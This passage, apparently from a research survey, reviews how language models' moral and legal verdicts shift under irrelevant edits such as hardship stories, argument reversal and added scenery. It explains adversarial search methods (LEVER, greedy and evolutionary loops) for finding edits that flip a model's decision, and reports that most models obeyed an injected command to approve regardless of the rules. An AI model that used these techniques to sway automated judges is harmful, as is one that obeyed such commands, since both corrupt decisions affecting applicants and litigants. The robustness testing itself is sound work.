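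- **Emotional:** The applicant describes insecure housing and personal danger.
- **Neutral:** A passage of nearly the same length describes something unrelated, such as a botanical garden.
- **Evidence:** The applicant's score is now 700, so the correct decision changes from refusal to approval.

The emotional and neutral versions varied in intensity and style. Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3-8B, answered each version up to 20 times. On average, the rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional text than with the neutral text (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4 points).

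A small study can easily miss a real effect, so an interval that includes zero does not prove that there is none. Chun and Elkins therefore ran an equivalence test, checking whether the whole interval lay within 3 points of zero, the largest difference they judged would not matter in practice. The average for the eight models passed. Mistral-7B on its own would have failed because its interval ran from −4.5 to −0.5, although missing responses make that result uncertain.

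The models gave the required decision in 82.2% of trials with changed evidence, so they were not simply rigid like Model A. Success rates were 97% to 100% for the finance and medical cases and much lower for two grade appeals, where the models had to judge whether a student's documents were good enough.

The prompts had told the models that personal stories were inadmissible, so Chun and Elkins also tested weaker instructions. Without the direct instruction to ignore the story, the shift was +1.0 points (interval −2.5 to +4.6). When they also removed the inadmissibility rules and placed the story among the facts, the shift was +2.4 points (interval −1.1 to +5.8). The second estimate is within the 3-point limit, and they describe the result that way, but its interval extends well beyond the limit. The experiment therefore does not establish equivalence under the hardest conditions.

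Immigration law was a small exception. Across five cases, stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.1. The effect is statistically detectable but small enough to pass the equivalence test. A case about an asylum deadline, with accounts of torture, showed no shift, while one about the residence requirement for citizenship shifted by 2.1 points. Llama-3-8B shifted by 6.1 points across the five cases, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.7, so the effect on this model exceeded the researchers' limit.

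Chun and Elkins then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write more persuasive stories. The average shift was 0.6 points, but the sample was smaller and the interval, from −3.6 to +4.8, was too wide to establish equivalence. They report a flip rate of 43.2% for these stories, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment. The higher rate may come from pairing answers from different cases. Three of the nine cases should end favourably, so pairing answers across cases at random would produce disagreement 44% of the time.

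Direct commands had a much larger effect than any story. When the prompt included an instruction to approve the request regardless of the rules, seven of the eight models generally followed it, and favourable decisions rose by 51 points.

### Reversing the arguments in hard appeals

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals that no simple threshold could settle. The real judges had disagreed in all of them, and five came from each of the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 wrote arguments for opposite sides, and a third model decided which party should win. The researchers then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Because this edit adds no fact, law or argument, it is much easier to defend as irrelevant than a paraphrase is.

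Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on which of 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting judged the case. To check for noise, Suttle and Lillis had each combination decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They conclude that reversal caused substantially more variation than this noise in almost all combinations.

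The comparison understates the noise, because two runs usually disagree more often than one run departs from the most common answer. If a model gives the most common answer to a single case 92% of the time, two runs on that case disagree about 15% of the time. If the 92% is an average across cases, the rate can be as low as 8%, which happens when the model always gives the same answer on some cases and splits evenly on the others. The last column of the table applies this correction to five of the set-ups.

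| Judge set-up | Winner changed after reversal | Most common answer, no arguments | Change expected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 11.2% | 92% | 8% to 15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 93% | 7% to 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 18.1% | 97% | 3% to 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 88% | 12% to 21% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 72% | 28% to 40% |

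By this estimate, noise could explain the whole effect in five of the 20 set-ups, including both Gemini 3.1 Pro settings. In the other 15, reversal changed more results than noise would, though sometimes only slightly. The estimate is rough because a model may be more or less consistent once it has arguments to read.

Some of the instability came from a preference for the party listed in a particular position. Three set-ups significantly favoured the party listed first and five the party listed second. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the highest rate of changed results but favoured neither position, with the first party winning 51.3% of the time. An audit that measured only average preference would have missed this instability.

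### Adding scenery and typing errors

People without lawyers often bury the important facts of a case in a long story. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal tests hide this difficulty because experts have already cleaned up the questions. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exams, to three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini).

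One experiment placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before each question and the same number after it. Another put two such sentences between every sentence of the question and between the answer choices. The added sentences contained no legal terms, numbers or instructions. Accuracy generally fell, and the three models' ranking by accuracy changed. Typing errors in every second, third or fourth word also generally lowered accuracy, though more errors did not always lower it further.

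Lou and Shin present this as a demonstration and draw no firm conclusions from it. With 100 questions, a measured accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 points, so small differences between the models could easily be due to chance. Lou and Shin also removed the line breaks from the questions with added scenery, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the missing line breaks. Still, the scenery is one of the edits in these studies that can most safely be considered irrelevant, because no exam answer could depend on it.

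### Why stories had little effect when other edits did

The scenery result and the hardship result do not conflict, because they come from different comparisons. Lou and Shin compared a question with added text to the same question without it. Chun and Elkins compared emotional text with neutral text of the same length. If any extra passage makes a model slightly worse, it does so equally for both of Chun and Elkins's versions, and the difference between them stays near zero. The amount of added text also differed. One sentence about a fine day had almost no effect in the tests by Hu and colleagues, whereas Lou and Shin added up to 60 sentences around a single question.

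The tasks differ in how easily an irrelevant edit can change the verdict. If a rule requires a credit score of 680, an applicant with 672 falls short whatever else they write. In a split appeal, as in the balanced moral dilemmas, a small influence can change the verdict. Chun and Elkins found tentative evidence of this when they tried three cases with vaguer rules. In one, the decision depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", and the emotional story raised the rate of favourable decisions by 8.2 points. The interval, −1.5 to +17.9, includes zero, so a larger study is needed to test the effect.

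Edits also differ in whether they point to an answer. A hardship story gives a reason for sympathy but does not indicate what the rule requires, whereas a lawyer's opinion names a crime and a command to approve names the decision. The edits that named a crime or decision had some of the largest effects, which suggests that models are more easily misled by text that supplies a conclusion than by text that only sets a mood. Changing the order of arguments is a different kind of influence because it adds no content.

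Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. Chun and Elkins mainly report the average shift in favourable decisions, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out, while Suttle and Lillis count every changed result. Cancellation hid little in the main hardship experiment, where the flip rate was 2.9%, but GPT-5 nano's results show that it can hide a lot elsewhere.

Newer and larger models may be more stable, but the evidence is mixed. Hu and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. In the study of appeals, reversal changed 11% to 18% of results for the large commercial models and 22% to 58% for the small ones. Yet Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, showed no average shift in the main hardship experiment and a clear one in the immigration cases, so a model's apparent stability can depend on the task. To separate these explanations, testers could run both edits on both tasks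 with the same models, adding hardship stories to split appeals and reversing two sides' arguments about a loan that the credit score already decides.

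## Optimised search for edits that flip a verdict

Most researchers who used language models to rewrite moral and legal cases chose their edits before seeing any verdicts on the edited cases. Adversarial search instead measures how each candidate edit affects the model judging the case and uses the results to choose what to try next.

### The optimisation problem

Let *x* be the original case, and let *p* be the probability that the model returns the verdict it usually gives on *x*. The search looks for an edit *t* that makes

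p(x) − p(t(x))

as large as possible, on the conditions that

V(x, t(x)) = 1 and size(t) ≤ k.

The first expression is the fall in the probability of the original verdict. *V* is the validator, which returns 1 if it accepts the edit as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The limit *k* may be a number of words, sentences or characters.

With only two possible verdicts, the majority verdict flips once *p(t(x))* drops below 0.5. With more, the original verdict can still be the most common at *p(t(x))* = 0.4, so the search should track the gap between its probability and that of the most common alternative.

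An edit must pass the validator whatever its score, because a large effect cannot make up for a material edit. If a tester instead added a relevance penalty to the score, the search could accept a slightly relevant edit because it lowered the probability more. The size limit keeps the edited text recognisable as the same case and leaves less room for a relevant fact that the validator might overlook.

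A graded score lets the search distinguish an edit that nearly flipped the verdict from one that had no effect, whereas a flip-or-no-flip score counts both simply as failures. *PROSE* (2026), a work on bias towards guilty verdicts, defines a graded score for criminal charges as the model's raw score for "charge established" minus its raw score for "charge not established". A positive result means that the model finds the charge established. If an edit lowers this margin from 6 to 2, the verdict stays the same, but the tester knows that the edit pushes towards a flip.

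Suppose a tester has 50 irrelevant sentences, and only one particular set of three flips the verdict. If the tester can see only whether the verdict flips, they may have to try all 19,600 sets of three. If they can also see the probability the model gives its original verdict, and each of the three sentences lowers it more than any of the other 47 does, they can find the three one at a time in 50 + 49 + 48 = 147 tries.

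Raj and Devi made only partial use of this advantage in their attack on court-case classifiers. They ranked words with a graded score, but their published procedure keeps a substitution only if the label has flipped. It would therefore never combine two synonyms that flip the label together but not separately. Their software may have worked differently, since they built it on an existing package.

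Some services report the probability of each possible answer. If a service doesn't, the tester has to run the model repeatedly and count the verdicts. With 20 runs, an estimate near 0.8 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Models that reason in writing before they answer need repeated runs even if the service reports probabilities, because the probability of a verdict depends on the reasoning the model has just written.

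### The search loop, with two rounds on one case

A search with a language model as proposer runs as follows.

1. Run the original case several times and estimate the probability of each verdict.
2. Ask the proposer for a few edits of the permitted kind, showing it the best edit so far and the scores of earlier candidates.
3. Discard any edit that the validator rejects. The validator sees neither the verdicts nor the scores.
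4. Run the model on the remaining versions and estimate the probability of the original verdict on each.
5. Keep the most effective edit, or several of them, and return to step 2 to build on it.
6. Stop when the probability has fallen far enough or the query budget, the number of runs allowed for the case, has run out.
7. Run the original and the chosen version again many times, and judge the edit by these new runs alone.

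The table uses invented numbers to show the loop applied to Nadia's lie about the inspection. Each version gets 20 runs, and the second round builds on the best edit from the first.

| Round | Change to the story | Validator | "At fault" in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | | 16 |
| 1 | The evening is clear | Accepts | 15 |
| 1 | The flat is on the third floor | Accepts | 16 |
| 1 | The flatmate is washing up | Accepts | 13 |
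| 1 | The flatmate has slept badly all week | Rejects | Not run |
| 2 | Washing up, and the evening is clear | Accepts | 12 |
| 2 | Washing up, and the kettle is blue | Accepts | 13 |
| 2 | Washing up, and a radio is playing | Accepts | 9 |
| 2 | Washing up, and Nadia apologises the next day | Rejects | Not run |

The validator rejects the edit about a week of bad sleep because it gives Nadia a better reason to lie, and the edit about an apology because remorse may reduce blame. These two edits might well have had the largest effects. After two rounds, the version with the washing-up and the radio gets an "at fault" verdict in only 9 of 20 runs, so the majority verdict appears to have flipped.

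The tester now runs the original and this version 100 more times each. The original gets "at fault" 79 times and the edited version 56 times, so the majority verdict has not flipped. The edit still has a real effect, because the fall of 23 points (95% interval about 10 to 36) is too large to put down to chance. The earlier 9 out of 20 was partly luck. A version with a true probability of 0.56 produces nine or fewer "at fault" verdicts in about 22% of batches of 20, and the search had picked the lowest of six results.

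The two rounds took 140 runs and the confirmation took 200. A tester with budget left could start a third round from the same edit.

### How search produces false flips

The risk of mistaking noise for a flip grows with the number of edits that a search tries. If a model returns its less common verdict on 5% of runs, whatever the edit, the chance that 50 edits with one run each produce at least one apparent flip is

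1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The tester can expect two or three false flips. Running every version five times and taking the majority verdict cuts the chance of getting any false flips to about 6%, but it takes 250 runs and helps little when the model is close to undecided.

Running each version once and then repeating only the apparent flips usually takes fewer runs. In this example, 20 fresh runs for each would bring the expected total to about 100. The fresh runs are a fair test because they weren't used to choose the edit. The original needs fresh runs too, since its first estimate may also have been due to chance. Confirmation needs more runs when a case is closer to evenly balanced.

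Graded scores have a similar problem. Suppose 50 edits have no effect, the true probability of the verdict is 0.80, and each version is run 20 times. The lowest of the 50 estimates will typically be around 0.60, so the best edit will seem to have lowered the probability by 20 percentage points.

The tester needs fresh runs even at temperature zero, because answers can still vary. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, attributes this variation to software and hardware. The tester must also make sure the service is not returning a stored copy of its earlier answer.

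### Choosing a search method

The main methods differ in how they use earlier results.

| Method | Use of earlier results | Cost | Variety of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | None | One evaluation per candidate | As wide as the proposer's |
| Greedy search | Builds on the single best edit | Candidates per round × rounds | Narrow |
| Beam or tree search | Builds on several good edits | Greedy cost × number kept, if every kept edit gets new candidates | Moderate |
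| Evolutionary search | Alters and combines a population of edits | Population × rounds | Wide, if the population stays varied |
| Trained proposer | Adjusts the proposer itself | High in training, low per case afterwards | May shrink to a few patterns that score well |

The number of runs grows quickly when each evaluation takes 20. A greedy search of ten rounds with four candidates each needs 800 runs per case, and a beam search that keeps three edits needs about 2,400. A genetic search with a population of 60 over 40 rounds would need 48,000. Those settings come from a search on film reviews that attacked classifiers, which need only one run per version.

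Random sampling is the simplest search method to run, and a tester can evaluate all the candidates at once. Shaw and colleagues assembled 60 emotional images and stories in advance and found that such distractors could shift moral judgments by more than 30%. A tester could turn this fixed test into a small exhaustive search by trying all 60 on each case and keeping the most disruptive.

Language models can also write the alterations in an evolutionary search. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, 2026) describes two such methods, EvoPrompt and GEPA, which people use to improve their instructions to models. A tester could apply them to the text of a case, selecting for edits that lower the probability of the original verdict. On chess positions, a genetic search was most useful for finding rare, large failures.

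None of these methods needs access to the internals of the model under test, because running the model repeatedly can supply the score. Internal access can reduce the number of queries needed by showing where to edit, as in the 2023 test that paraphrased the most heavily weighted fact of a human-rights case.

*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trained a proposer against Delphi, a model of moral judgment. Delphi takes a short description of an action and gives probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good". The proposer writes a question about the action, such as who received an offered cup of coffee. A second model generates one answer that supports the usual judgment and one that weakens it, and the system adds each answer to a separate copy of the description. The proposer's reward is the difference between Delphi's probabilities for the two copies, and reinforcement learning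 makes high-reward questions more likely.

Pyatkin and colleagues compared the trained question proposer with sampling and ranking, in which a program writes questions with 14 different openings and picks the one whose simulated answers produce the largest difference between verdicts. On 500 test situations, human raters found more of the trained proposer's questions relevant and informative than those of any other method. The trained proposer needs simulated answers only during training, while ranking has to simulate answers to every candidate question for each new situation.

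ClarifyDelphi looks for context that should affect the verdict. For example, offering coffee to a toddler is worse than offering it to a colleague. Pyatkin and colleagues contrast useful questions with ones like "When did you offer it?", whose answers should make little difference. To find irrelevant edits, a tester could train a proposer on these less useful questions and reward it whenever the answers changed the verdict.

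### Persuading a model without adding facts

Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) report the most complete published search of this type in *Same Facts, Different Decision*. Their main target was Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns only a probability, a choice or a score for other software to act on. They added comments, each labelled as coming from an outsider, to the text Jev was judging. The comments could interpret the facts in the record or argue about how to apply the question, but could not add facts, contradict the record, claim authority or demand an answer.

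Their method, LEVER, has one language model write comments and another check them. The writer gets one of four broad kinds of argument at a time, such as reinterpreting an existing fact or the question's standard. The checker is not given the correct answer, the purpose of the attack or how well a comment worked, so the search cannot bias it towards accepting successful comments. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), which uses a language model to alter legal context, also separates writing from quality assessment.

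LEVER is a tree search. It can return to any earlier set of comments, and it favours sets that have moved Jev closest to a wrong answer and that it has not extended often. It also favours kinds of argument that have worked well or that it has rarely tried. The search was limited to ten comments of up to 400 characters each and 100 queries to Jev per question. Once a set succeeds, the search removes any comment that is not necessary for the flip.

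Wang and colleagues counted a flip only if the answer crossed the decision boundary by at least a tenth of the scale, which excludes answers that stay close to it. They took 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and attacked the 216 that Jev answered correctly. Another model, not used in the search, then checked the successful comments for new facts and other violations.

| Text added | Correct decisions flipped | Flipped, and passed the independent check |
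|---|---|---|
| None (same question again) | 1.4% | |
| Neutral note | 1.4% | |
| Fixed opinion naming a wrong answer | 17.1% | |
| JevOut, an earlier search that may add facts | 56.6% | 10.9% |
| LEVER | 34.7% | 30.1% |

JevOut flipped more decisions than LEVER, but 99 of JevOut's 125 successes contained new facts, so many of the changed answers may have been right for the changed text. JevOut handles only multiple-choice questions, so the researchers had to recast two of the three benchmarks for it, which makes the overall comparison imperfect. On the third, MuSR, the researchers tested both methods on identical questions, and 40 of LEVER's 44 flips passed the check, compared with 2 of JevOut's 40.

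The first two rows measure noise with a single extra query, whereas LEVER had dozens of chances to find a random flip. Wang and colleagues therefore queried Jev five more times on every successful version, with stored answers turned off. Very few of these flips can be noise, because 72 of the 75 appeared all five times, and for 71 of the 75, Jev also answered the original question correctly at least four times out of five.

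The adaptive parts of the search added little. On a subset of 59 questions, three runs of the full method produced 21, 24 and 22 flips. Choosing the kind of argument at random produced 21, and hiding earlier results from the writer produced 19. Replacing the four kinds of argument with one general instruction produced only 5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the structure of the arguments matters far more than learning which kind to use. But none of their variants replaced the search with independent comments that ignored Jev's probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how much the search gained over random sampling with the same writer and budget.

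These flips are errors only because the benchmarks have known answers. Wang and colleagues reason that a comment that adds no fact cannot change the correct decision, so a flip away from that decision must be wrong. In a closely balanced appeal, however, a lawyer's argument about how to read a legal standard may be a good reason to decide differently, so a comment that adds no facts is not always an irrelevant edit. Wang and colleagues accept that some readers will think reinterpreting a question's standard changes the question. Without such reinterpretations, LEVER still produced 15 flips on the questions where the full method produced 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

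### Why a successful search gives no failure rate

LEVER's search chose the comments for their effect, so its 34.7% does not estimate how often Jev errs in ordinary use. A classifier's accuracy under attack has the same limitation. The neutral note changed only 1.4% of answers.

The measured flip rate also depends on the searcher. When Wang and colleagues gave LEVER a stronger writer, its rate of flips that passed the independent check rose from 34% to 58% on the same subset of questions, although Jev had not changed. The measured rate is therefore only a lower bound on how many cases a permitted edit can flip, and that bound holds only if the flips are repeatable and the edits are valid.

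Researchers can still use search results to compare models if the budget, writer, validator and cases are the same. In comparisons between Jev and each of five other models, on questions that both models answered correctly, LEVER flipped 15% to 31% of Jev's decisions and 47% to 67% of the other models' decisions.

### Using explanations to choose the edit

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small classifiers that sort film reviews by sentiment, news stories by topic and software reports by type. They used an attribution method to score each word's influence on a classifier's answer. A language model then removed or softened the most influential word, or inserted a distracting one. Automatic checks rejected versions that changed the meaning too much or read unnaturally.

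This is guided selection with a single rewrite, not the repeated rounds of a full search. Chen and Besenk tried three attribution methods. One follows gradients through the network, one uses attention weights, and the third, occlusion, hides each word in turn, much like the first step of TextFooler. Occlusion worked best on all the models. It needs only the output scores, so access to the models' internals brought no advantage in this experiment.

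The automatic checks removed most of the apparent failures from crude edits. Deleting the most influential word changed one classifier's answer on 17.57% of film reviews, but only 1.71% remained after the checks.

Chen and Besenk report that their approach found 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler methods. That ratio appears to compare the average for edits written by a language model (3.70%) with the average for three rule-based methods (about 1.61%), so it combines the benefit of choosing the right word with the benefit of better writing. The next table separates these two benefits by using edits written by the language model in both columns.

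| Language model's edit | Influential word chosen | Word chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or soften a word | 4.63% | 3.91% |
| Insert a distracting word | 2.76% | 2.67% |

Choosing the influential word gave a small, statistically reliable gain for the first kind of edit and no clear gain for the second. The average gain across both was about 12%. Most of the advantage came from how the edits were written. Similarly, the kinds of argument mattered more than the adaptive search in LEVER.

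The language model wrote better edits than the rule-based methods but was slower, taking about 4.71 seconds to produce and check each edit, compared with 0.22 seconds. At those speeds, the rule-based methods would find roughly nine times as many verified failures in the same period. Many of those failures would be unusable, because human readers judged only 9% to 24% of the rule-based edits both fluent and faithful to the original label, compared with 74% of the edits in which the language model removed or softened a word.

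### Searches on moral and legal verdicts

Very few published studies use optimised search to find irrelevant edits that flip moral or legal verdicts. Raj and Devi's attack on legal classifiers is the clearest example, but the models it attacked are now obsolete. LEVER and the explanation-guided tests used other kinds of questions, and ClarifyDelphi looked for context that should affect the verdict.

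*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) uses random selection rather than optimisation, despite the word "adversarial" in its title. The program picks two pressures at random from a preset list of five: time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflict of interest. A language model rewrites an ordinary request to include them. After each answer, the program continues the conversation with another randomly chosen pressure, regardless of how earlier answers scored. Jamshidi and colleagues distinguish their aim of observing how behaviour changes as pressure builds up from a search for successful attacks.

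Their test doesn't measure verdicts either. It scores toxic wording, unsafe advice and refusals, and a refusal raises the robustness score, so a model can score well by declining to judge. Some of the pressures also change facts that are relevant to the answer. In one example, a request for advice about a workplace dispute is changed so that the dispute involves the user's close friend and a manager expects the user to take the friend's side. That gives the user a conflict of interest, which is a good reason for the model to give different advice.

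Two legal studies come close in other ways. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) applies what it calls adversarial attacks to legal texts, but these are random extra characters and automatic word substitutions, with no sign that the model's answers guide them. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) does optimise, but it searches for instructions that help models get better grades from a language-model examiner on law exam questions, and it leaves the questions unchanged. It compares candidate instructions using a single performance estimate for each and acknowledges that it did not measure the uncertainty, so luck may have influenced which ones it selected.

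LEVER's flips passed the independent check on 59.7% of the MuSR questions, which ask for a judgment about a long story, but on only 17.6% of yes-or-no questions and 15.5% of review ratings. Questions about blame in a personal conflict or vague legal standards resemble the MuSR questions more than the other two kinds, so a search might succeed more often on them than on a loan decision based on a credit score. For cases without agreed answers, a tester would have to exclude edits that add arguments and use edits such as changes to the scenery or the order of the parties, which may be much weaker.

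## How to check that an edit is irrelevant

A flip is evidence of an error only if the edit gave no reason for a different verdict. No proposer can guarantee this, so a validator has to accept or reject each edit. Every material edit it wrongly accepts can inflate the flip rate. Word-substitution searches from the BERT era provided early evidence that this happens often.

### Early warnings from word substitution

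In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether edits made by TextFooler and an earlier genetic search, GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the text. People answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers set 4 as the minimum for a valid edit, but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which seems a fair reading of the new text.

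The wording of the question matters in such a survey. Earlier studies often asked only whether two texts were similar, and Morris and colleagues suspected that people would say yes whenever the texts differed by only a few words, even if the difference changed the meaning.

They then ran TextFooler's search with stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between the word vectors of a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum similarity between the original and edited passages to 0.98, and rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error.

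| Texts | Meaning preserved, original limits | Meaning preserved, strict limits | Flips, original limits | Flips, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

This drop shows that a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how strict the validator was. TextFooler's search had appeared better than GeneticAttack's because its limits were looser. When both used the same limits, GeneticAttack's search flipped slightly more labels. The drop doesn't prove, however, that most of the original flips came from invalid edits, because strict limits also reject harmless edits.

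The limit on individual words had the larger effect. Removing it raised the strict version's success rate to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset, while removing the limit on whole passages raised it only to between 23% and 45%. This adds to the doubts about Raj and Devi's attack on long court judgments, where the limit on whole texts was only 0.5.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, checked edits from a wider range of attacks while building AdvGLUE, a test of general language tasks. They state that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks changed the meaning or misled human readers, but their own breakdown supports a lower figure. An automatic filter first removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool all three of the models used to create them or changed too many words, and neither reason shows that the meaning had changed.

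Five people then labelled each remaining example. About 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four of the five agreed, and another 20% to 30% failed because the agreed label differed from the original. In total, people rejected about 50% to 70% of these examples. The automatic filter may have raised that share, since an edit that changes the right answer is likely to change all three models' answers.

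AdvGLUE's human check suits a test of verdicts better than a similarity score does, because asking people to label the edited text tests whether the right answer has stayed the same. Changing the rain in Nadia's story to a clear sky alters the meaning of the text but gives no reason for a new verdict, so a check that requires the same meaning would reject a good edit. However, the human check depends on people agreeing. On moral cases, a rule that drops every example without a strong majority would remove many of the closely balanced cases, where models flip most.

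### False alarms that survive repetition

Language models now write many of the edits. Their output is usually fluent, but they still change things they shouldn't. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the hand check that Terragni summarised, in which about 62% of apparent violations were genuine. The paper's tool, LLMorph, applied 36 kinds of edit to questions for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, and the models' answers broke the expected relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests.

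The three researchers divided a sample of these violations between them. The sample contained 967 violations according to their detailed account, but 937 according to their introduction. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and kind of edit, so the 62% is an average over those combinations and could differ from the share among all violations.

Faulty edits were the most common cause of false alarms. One edit meant to misspell a word in "What is the capital of Chile?" turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. The next most common cause was comparing free-form answers, such as two different ways of saying that the answer is unknown. Categorical verdicts avoid most problems with comparison. In the one task with three fixed answers, comparing the outputs caused no false alarms, which leaves faulty edits as the main threat to tests of verdicts.

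Cho and colleagues also ran every failing test nine more times, 99,099 tests in all. In their hand-checked sample, 21% of the genuine errors appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty edits. The false alarms recurred more often because when an edit changes the question so that the two versions have different right answers, a competent model will keep answering them differently.

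Repeated runs are the standard protection against noise, but they don't protect against invalid edits and can increase their share of the violations counted. An investigator who counted only violations that appeared in all ten runs would keep invalid edits at more than twice the rate of genuine errors.

### What each kind of validator can miss

Investigators have used five main kinds of validator, and each has its own blind spots.

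| Validator | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert audit | Whether specialists see a reason for a new verdict | Faults outside the sample, and errors that the experts share |
| Similarity score | Whether the two texts are close in general meaning | A small change to a decisive phrase |
| Word-list rule | Whether the edit adds too many words from a list | A material fact in neutral words |
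| Panel of language models | Whether several models accept the edit | Errors that the models share |
| Formal rules of law | Whether the edit changes a condition in the rule | Facts that bear on a vague condition or on proof |

Both simple automatic checks, a similarity score and a list of moral words, can fail on Nadia's story. In the original, she "knew this was false" when she told her flatmate that the landlord had called off the inspection. Changing this to "thought this was true" turns the lie into an honest mistake, but the two texts would probably still get a high similarity score because they are almost identical. Adding "An untidy room would end his tenancy" raises the stakes considerably without using any obviously moral word. A word list can also reject good edits, such as one that mentions a murder mystery playing on the television, which has no bearing on the lie.

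Experts can catch all of these, but they are slow and usually see only a sample. They also need a question about the specific case, such as "Does this detail give any reason to judge Nadia's conduct differently?" If asked "Is this detail morally relevant?", they may give a general opinion about weather or jobs. It helps if the experts don't know which edits flipped a verdict, because they might otherwise look harder for faults in some edits than in others.

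Another option is to have one group of people judge the original and a second group judge the edited version, then accept the edit if the verdicts match. This test can reject an irrelevant edit, because human verdicts can also change for bad reasons. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, for example, found that the order of dilemmas affected even professional philosophers' verdicts. The test can also accept a relevant edit if it gives a real reason that is too weak to change most people's minds.

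A panel of language models is fast enough to check every edit, but its value depends on how independent the models' mistakes are. If each of three models misses 20% of material edits, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel will miss 20%, the same as one model. For models trained on similar text and tuned in similar ways, the panel's miss rate is likely to be somewhere between 0.8% and 20%.

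A tester can estimate how often a panel misses material edits by planting some that are known to be material. If the panel accepts a quarter of them as irrelevant, its estimated miss rate on edits of that kind is 25%. The planted edits should include subtle ones, because a panel that catches every change from theft to murder may still overlook a change in what the defendant knew.

Formal rules offer the most reliable check where they exist. If someone has translated a statute into a form that a program can process, the program can compute whether an edit changes the legal result. But a person or a model must first translate the story's facts into the same form, and any mistake in that translation carries over into the result.

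### Asking a model to certify relevance

If a tester asks a language model to confirm that an edit is irrelevant, the check relies on the same ability the test is meant to measure. Kilov and colleagues raise the same objection to using one model to grade another's moral sensitivity, which is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation.

A validator can wrongly reject an edit or wrongly accept one. If it wrongly treats a person's accent as relevant to their honesty, it will reject every edit that changes an accent, so the test will leave out the edits that would expose the same prejudice in the model under test. If it wrongly treats a person's intention as irrelevant to blame, it will accept edits that change the intention, and the test will penalise a model for responding correctly. When the validator and the model under test share a mistaken view of relevance, the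 model can score well because the test doesn't detect the mistake.

The circularity does less harm in one case, when the model under test classifies a detail as irrelevant but its verdict reliably changes with that detail. Its verdicts then conflict with its own stated standard, whether or not that standard is right. The tester has found an inconsistency without settling what is morally relevant, but can't conclude that the changed verdict is the mistaken one, because the detail might in fact be relevant and the changed verdict correct.

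### When relevant facts lie among irrelevant ones

Experiments can help show how far a model can be trusted as a validator. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared how well six models and people identified the morally relevant features of a case. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each comparison, a member of the public read two answers without being told who wrote them and chose the one that better identified the relevant features.

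The first experiment used 12 cases from published research, and most of the cases presented the moral problem clearly. Four of the six models did better than lay people, and none did worse. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished cases, removing morally loaded language and placing the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Three models did worse than lay people on these cases, and the other three did about as well.

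The differences were moderate. The study reports them as log-odds, which convert into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's answer to the lay person's.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |

Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people on the new cases. The assessors may have been unable to recognise expert work, or expertise may add little to this task.

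The irrelevant details may not have caused the decline. The new cases also lacked loaded words, and the models could not have seen them in training, though they might have seen the published ones. A cleaner test would have presented each new case both with and without the extra detail. The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but took each model's first answer.

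### MORPH-1K

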